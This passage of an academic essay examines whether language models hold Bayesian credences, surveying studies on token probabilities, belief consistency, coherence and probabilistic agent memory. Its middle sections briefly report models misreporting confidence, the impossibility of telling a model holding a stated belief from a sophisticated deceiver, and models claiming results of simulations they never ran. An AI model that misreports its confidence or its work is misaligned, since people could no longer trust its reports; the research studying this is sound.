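On one reading, an agent that fails a transfer test has no posterior, because it could have applied a posterior to the new price. The agent with the table has learnt a fact about the old game, that buying after three heads pays, rather than a degree of belief about the coin.

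On the other reading, the agent has a posterior that is tied to a fixed prior and goal. To find the right entry in its table, the agent must remember how many of the four tosses landed heads, which is a sufficient statistic for the coin's bias. Replacing the table with one for the new price would make the agent play perfectly without any change to its memory, so the fault is in the step from memory to choice. Similarly, Feder and Urbanke's transformers can match a posterior predictive very closely while being limited to one prior, and the shortcut that Lin and colleagues propose would approximate a posterior only near familiar cases.

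I think the second reading is right about what the memory contains, and the first is right that the agent cannot use it freely. Haefner and colleagues require later processing to follow the laws of probability. By that standard, the table agent's count doesn't encode a posterior, but it would if the agent calculated prices from the count.

How an agent relearns can show which kind of failure occurred. Suppose each round has ten tosses instead of four. When the price rises from 50p to 80p, the agent should no longer buy after six, seven or eight heads. An agent that compares a credence with a threshold has only the threshold to relearn, so losses after eight heads should also make it less likely to buy after six or seven. A table learner has to correct the three entries separately.

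Success must also be interpreted carefully, because a large enough lookup table can pass many transfer tests. In the four-toss game, a table covering every whole-penny price from 1p to 99p and every number of heads needs only 495 entries. An agent using it would respond perfectly to any change in price, but would fail if the coins came from a different mint. The most informative tests therefore go beyond anything the agent has practised. People's transfer scores were lowest on such tests.

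## Attributing uncertainty to language models

Researchers can look for uncertainty in a language model in more ways than in most agents in transfer tests. They can inspect its internal activity, read the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, or ask it how sure it is. These methods may give different results, so anyone who calls a model uncertain has to say which one they count as measuring its uncertainty.

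### Where the uncertainty might be

Training ends with a single setting of the weights, which normally stays fixed while people use the model. Bayesian uncertainty about the weights would be a probability distribution over many settings, which ordinary training doesn't produce. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) accepts that a trained network can approximate a posterior predictive, but adds that this doesn't make its training Bayesian updating over weights. The weights play a similar role to the counting agent's prior and formula.

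A language model's internal activity changes with every token it reads. In small transformers, this activity can closely match the beliefs of an exact Bayesian. The model uses it to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. If a user asks how confident the model is, it generates an answer such as "80%" by sampling from those probabilities, so another attempt may produce a different figure.

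Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about the same case five times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Two conversations with the same model can therefore produce different beliefs. In a blog post, Wilder asks whether a belief belongs to the base model, the model with its instructions, the model with a whole conversation, or a persona the model adopts.

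### Why a token probability is not a credence

A token probability concerns which piece of text comes next. A credence concerns a claim about the world, however someone words it. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use the claim that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*. Suppose a user asks "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and the model gives these probabilities:

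| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| "yes", "sure" or "absolutely" | 0.15 |
| "No" | 0.15 |
| "probably" | 0.12 |
| Unrelated words | 0.08 |

If the credence is the probability of "Yes", it is 0.50. But "sure" affirms the same claim, and adding the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens gives 0.65. If we also ignore every token except affirmations and denials, the credence is 0.65/0.80, or about 0.81. That leaves out "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of writing "probably" with a 50% chance of writing "Yes".

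The wording of the question can also vary. "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" is about the same claim but may produce different probabilities, and no wording is the single correct one.

The user also controls a setting called temperature, $T$, which changes how the model turns its raw scores $x_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

If "Yes" and "No" are the only options and "Yes" has a probability of 0.75 at $T=1$, it has a probability of 0.90 at $T=0.5$ and 0.63 at $T=2$, even though the model has received no new evidence about the film. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the least arbitrary choice, but using it doesn't solve the problem of wording.

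### Do models have credences, and can we measure them?

Keeling and Street defend three claims. The first is that researchers who attribute confidence to a model generally mean it literally, as a description of a mental state like human credence. Such attributions look like descriptions, and researchers support them with measurements. They can't be shorthand for token probabilities, because they concern films and chemistry as well as words. Researchers also want more than useful numbers. Many say they want honest models, and they worry that a model might merely imitate a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model has its own confidence to misreport.

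One can reply that a literal statement about credence can describe a pattern in choices, as the behavioural view holds, rather than a mental state. Keeling and Street reject this reading partly because the researchers they discuss relied on reports and repeated answers instead of choices. That objection doesn't apply to some newer work. Smolin and Wilder, for example, collect choices and assess belief attributions purely by how well those attributions predict behaviour.

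The second claim is that models plausibly have credences, although the evidence is inconclusive. Some models can navigate a simulated environment through typed commands and then describe its layout, and the best explanation might be that they have degrees of confidence about the layout. Probes can also distinguish true statements from false ones better than chance. Keeling and Street give little weight to models' own reports, since models learn to imitate people, who do have credences.

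They themselves raise the main objection, that statistical patterns in language might explain the same abilities. A probe's success doesn't settle the matter either, because the probe could be picking up desires that happen to line up with the truth, and a state that marks a statement as true need not come in degrees.

Smolin and Wilder's main experiment speaks to the question of degrees. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they collected 16 outputs, of which three were probability judgements and 13 were decisions. They then inferred a single number $z$ for each case, as the model's degree of belief, and required the chance of choosing an action to rise steadily with it:

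$$\ln\frac{P(a_j=1\mid z)}{P(a_j=0\mid z)}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\ln\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0$$

Here $a_j$ is the model's decision on prompt $j$, and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are constants fitted to that prompt. For capable models, a $z$ inferred from one kind of output ranked cases correctly on the other kind 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. This result would be unlikely if the model had unrelated habits for each type of question. Still, one number can summarise behaviour that has several internal causes, and Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state.

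Third, Keeling and Street argue that present methods may fail to measure credences even if models have them. A single stated confidence depends on random sampling. Asking many times reduces this randomness, but the spread of answers depends on temperature and other settings, and nobody has explained why the spread should reveal a credence. Token probabilities are a problematic measure because they depend on how a claim is worded.

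I think the best reply is that a measurement can be noisy and still be good. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the most capable models, one stated probability gave more than 90% of the predictive performance they got from all the other answers. But the check only compares outputs with other outputs, so a model that misreported its confidence and acted consistently with the false report would pass.

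In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test, in which a model's stated probability must be a sufficient statistic. If that probability captures everything the model can tell about a patient's condition, then the model's decision, made in a separate conversation, should not help an observer predict the true diagnosis any better. All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, but only by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. A model could fail this test without having a second, hidden belief, because if its stated probability is a noisy reading of one belief, a decision based on the same belief will add information.

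Yamin and colleagues also proved a limit on such tests. A model that passes this test, and whose choices shift in the right direction as its stated probability rises, behaves exactly like some nearly rational agent that holds the stated belief. Nobody could tell from its behavior whether the model holds that belief or is a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver.

### Four conditions for a belief inside the model

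*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) recommends looking for beliefs in a language model's internal representations. It is doubtful whether a model cares about winning a bet, but researchers can see and alter all of its internal activity. The paper proposes four conditions that a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The counting agent shows whether a compact, implicit memory could meet them.

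Accuracy requires that the beliefs researchers decode be mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. Otherwise they wouldn't help explain the model's success. Counts can meet this condition, since after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the curve they determine is concentrated near a bias of 0.7. But decoded beliefs can easily be accurate by accident. One set of probes for truth scored above 80% on common facts, but fell to 40–60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

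The second condition, coherence, requires that decoded beliefs roughly obey the laws of probability, extend to logical combinations, and stay the same when someone rewords a claim. Counts meet this condition almost automatically, because converting them into a Beta curve produces a probability distribution that gives a probability for any claim about the bias. But this coherence comes largely from the conversion, since even arbitrary numbers become coherent if the decoder turns them into a Beta curve. Herrmann and Levinstein likewise warn that other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe, can look coherent.

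Uniformity is the hardest condition for a compact memory to meet. It requires one decoding method to work across different subjects, so that researchers can use it where they don't already know the answers. An agent with a compact memory might store counts for a coin and a mean and variance for its own position, and a decoder for one would be useless for the other. The agent could still meet the condition if researchers had a general rule for choosing the decoder. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and expect its form to change as methods improve. They cite weak evidence against uniformity in current models, where the direction in a network's activity that marks truth differs between positive and negative statements about cities.

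The last condition is use, meaning that the model relies on the representation to generate text in the way a person relies on a belief. Researchers can test this by altering the representation. If a model recommends an umbrella for a rainy walk, weakening its representation that umbrellas keep people dry should make the advice worse. The counting agent passes a similar test, since changing its stored counts from three heads and one tail to five heads and one tail raises its forecast of heads from 0.67 to 0.75.

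None of Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions requires beliefs to change by Bayes' rule. They leave belief change for later work, partly because philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires a particular way of updating. A representation could therefore meet all four conditions even if the agent that has it isn't Bayesian.

### How coherent are current models?

Early tests of coherence compared models' answers to related questions. In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. For any two events $A$ and $B$, the laws of probability require both of these sums to be zero:

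$$P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)$$

$$P(A)+P(B\text{ but not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B)$$

The models' errors followed the human pattern, in which the first sum is close to zero on average and the second is too high. The Bayesian sampler theory of human judgement predicts this pattern. If every answer is pulled towards 0.5, so that a probability $p$ becomes $0.8p+0.1$, the extra 0.1s cancel in the first sum but leave 0.1 in the second. Zhu and Griffiths favoured this explanation for the models too, but a model that always answered 0.5 would show the same pattern. Larger models were more coherent.

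*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o respond to evidence. On science questions, a passage supporting the right answer raised GPT-4o's average stated confidence from 0.93 to 0.99, as it should. An irrelevant passage should have made no difference but lowered it to 0.86, and a passage with false information lowered it to 0.88. GPT-3.5's drop after false information was not statistically significant. These averages are hard to interpret as updates because they measure confidence in whatever answer the model gave. If a false passage changes the answer from "mitochondria" to "chloroplasts", the confidence levels before and after are for different hypotheses.

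Current models do much better. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them on the law of total probability. Suppose a model reads a news source's track record and gives a 70% chance that the source is careful. It also says that a report is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 40% likely if not. It should then give the report a probability of

$$0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.4=0.75.$$

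Potash asked each question in a separate conversation, so a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least coherent. Its average gap was 0.37 in log-odds, somewhat larger than the gap that an answer of 0.80 would give in this example.

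Potash also reworded some questions to distinguish unstable answers from persistent contradictions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, while Gemini's often persisted. Averaging over several wordings would therefore help GLM more. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors about the true probability, so incoherence can be a sign of error even when the true probability is unknown.

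Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that coherence depends strongly on whether a model can see its earlier answers. They asked three models for probabilities of related future events and checked whether a bookmaker could exploit the answers. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, a bookmaker could do so in more than half the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When they were asked in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

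Filbry and colleagues also invented worlds with eight classes of protein and gave models the exact probabilities of experimental results. Without written reasoning, the models' posteriors soon diverged from the correct ones. Newer models often picked the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, they came very close to the exact posterior. In a harder version that had no exact formula, models without tools sometimes reported the results of simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it wrote a real simulation and matched the Bayesian benchmark.

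These results show that a model can calculate a posterior, but the posterior may be in the transcript rather than in the model. When a model writes out Bayes' rule line by line, the transcript contains the intermediate results, and the model can read them back. A person may likewise work out a posterior on paper without having had it in mind beforehand. Potash's separate conversations are better evidence of consistent judgement, although the models could reason before each answer there too.

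Other studies find limits to models' updating. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models update in a roughly Bayesian way but get worse over long interactions. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that a model's forecasts can't be exactly Bayesian if they depend on the order of data whose order shouldn't matter. The martingale test led to a similar conclusion for older models.

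### Giving an agent a memory with probabilities

Engineers can also store the uncertainty outside the model. Many agents built on language models keep notes between sessions, but these usually record only one conclusion from each observation. If an online service times out a few times, the agent may write "service failed" and avoid the service from then on, so it never finds out that the fault was temporary.

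Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, built a system called BeliefMem that keeps several conclusions, each with a probability, and shows them all to the agent. When a new observation supports a conclusion with strength $\Delta$, its probability $p$ becomes

$$p'=\min\big(1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),\;0.99\big).$$

One supporting observation of strength 0.7 raises a conclusion from 0.70 to 0.91, and a second raises it to 0.97. If an observation supports a rival conclusion, the system lowers the original conclusion to 0.25.

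On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, an agent with BeliefMem succeeded 60% of the time using half of the available memory data. The best rival memory system reached 54%, and an agent with no memory reached 22%. The gains were smaller on questions about long conversations, where BeliefMem scored 42.4 with GPT-4o mini and the best rival's published score was 41.0. After Liao and colleagues planted false conclusions in memory, BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a version that stored single conclusions did.

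It is less clear how much of this comes from the probabilities. Replacing them with single conclusions cut the conversation score to 22.6, but several existing systems that also store single conclusions score far higher, so the replacement may have damaged the system in other ways.

BeliefMem's memory is less Bayesian than the counting agent's, although it looks more like a list of probabilities. Two explanations of the same timeout can both start at 0.7 or more, even if they can't both be true. One contrary observation lowers a conclusion's value to 0.25 whether one observation or ten had supported it, so the current value doesn't show how much evidence there was, although the system does archive earlier values. Liao and colleagues describe the numbers as confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities.

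*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tries a more orthodox rule. For each search result, a language model estimates a likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the result would be if the answer to a question were yes than if it were no. The agent adds the logarithms of these ratios to its log-odds. The paper notes that an exact update would need the full history or a sufficient summary of it. For example, if two news articles repeat the same rumour, the second should barely change the log-odds, but the agent can discount it only if it remembers the first.

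### Ten coin tosses in a prompt

Suppose a user tells a language model that a coin has landed heads seven times and tails three times, lists the ten tosses in order, and asks for a one-word prediction of the next toss. The model gives "heads" a probability of 0.67 and "tails" 0.33. The tokens match propositions unusually well here, because each word stands for one result.

The model is uncertain about the next toss, at least in the sense that its output is spread over both results. This does not show that it is uncertain about the coin's bias. With a flat prior, the posterior is Beta(8,4), which gives a credence of 0.89 that the coin favours heads and a forecast of 0.67 that the next toss lands heads. An agent certain that the bias is 2/3 would make the same forecast. *BayesBench* (2026) showed models up to 100 tosses one at a time and found that their forecasts usually moved in the right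 direction, but it notes that each forecast gives only the mean of a posterior, not its width.

Someone who thinks behaviour is enough would ask how the model's forecasts respond to further tosses. If the model is certain of the bias, another head changes nothing. If it shares the counting agent's posterior, another head raises the forecast to 0.69. The contrast is clearer with longer records. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses one record with 15 heads in 16 tosses and another with 58 in 64. With a flat prior, the forecast is 0.89 for both. The prompt then adds 16 tosses with only two heads, which should lower the forecast to 0.53 after the short record but only to 0.74 after the long one. A model that made both adjustments would be treating the short record's forecast as less secure, even though both forecasts started the same.

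An observer could also use predictive resampling, letting the model continue the list many times. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) does this with a small transformer trained on coins with a flat prior. The paper runs 1,000 continuations of 450 tosses and compares the resulting distribution with the exact Beta posterior. For a commercial model, the observer would also have to check that rewording the prompt didn't change the result, and that the model treated the tosses as coming from one unchanging coin.

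On the third view, the evidence must show that a consistent reading of the model's states exists, and this is almost too easy to show. The ten tosses are still in the prompt, so different sequences can leave the model in different states. If they do, an observer can assign each state the exact posterior for its sequence, and the assigned beliefs will follow Bayes' rule until the prompt is full. This works for any prior, and even for an untrained network. To choose between these readings, the observer must also require that the beliefs predict the model's forecasts. If those forecasts are exchangeable and the observer knows them for every possible continuation, only one posterior fits, and the third view then leads to the same conclusion as the fourth.

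For someone who accepts implicit encodings, how the model produces its forecasts also matters. Researchers would need to find activity that determines the posterior, perhaps by tracking the numbers of heads and tails, and show that the model uses it properly. If they changed that activity from seven heads and three tails to five of each, the forecast should move from 0.67 to 0.50, and later tosses should then shift it by the amounts Bayes' rule gives. A model that had memorised a separate answer for each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses, and for every continuation, would satisfy the behavioural view but not this one.

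On the strictest view, the model must have parts that represent the probabilities of different biases. The 0.67 is an explicit probability, but it is about the toss, not the bias. Researchers could show that the model meets the requirement by finding a direction in its activity for each of several possible biases, with weights that match the posterior, as they have for small transformers trained on a few biased dice. If they found only the two counts, the model would not represent its uncertainty about the bias on the strict view, though it could still count as uncertain on the other three. The model might also write out a table of possible biases with a probability for each and calculate its forecast from that. The transcript would then contain the posterior explicitly, and whether the model met the strict requirement would depend on whether the transcript counts as part of its memory.
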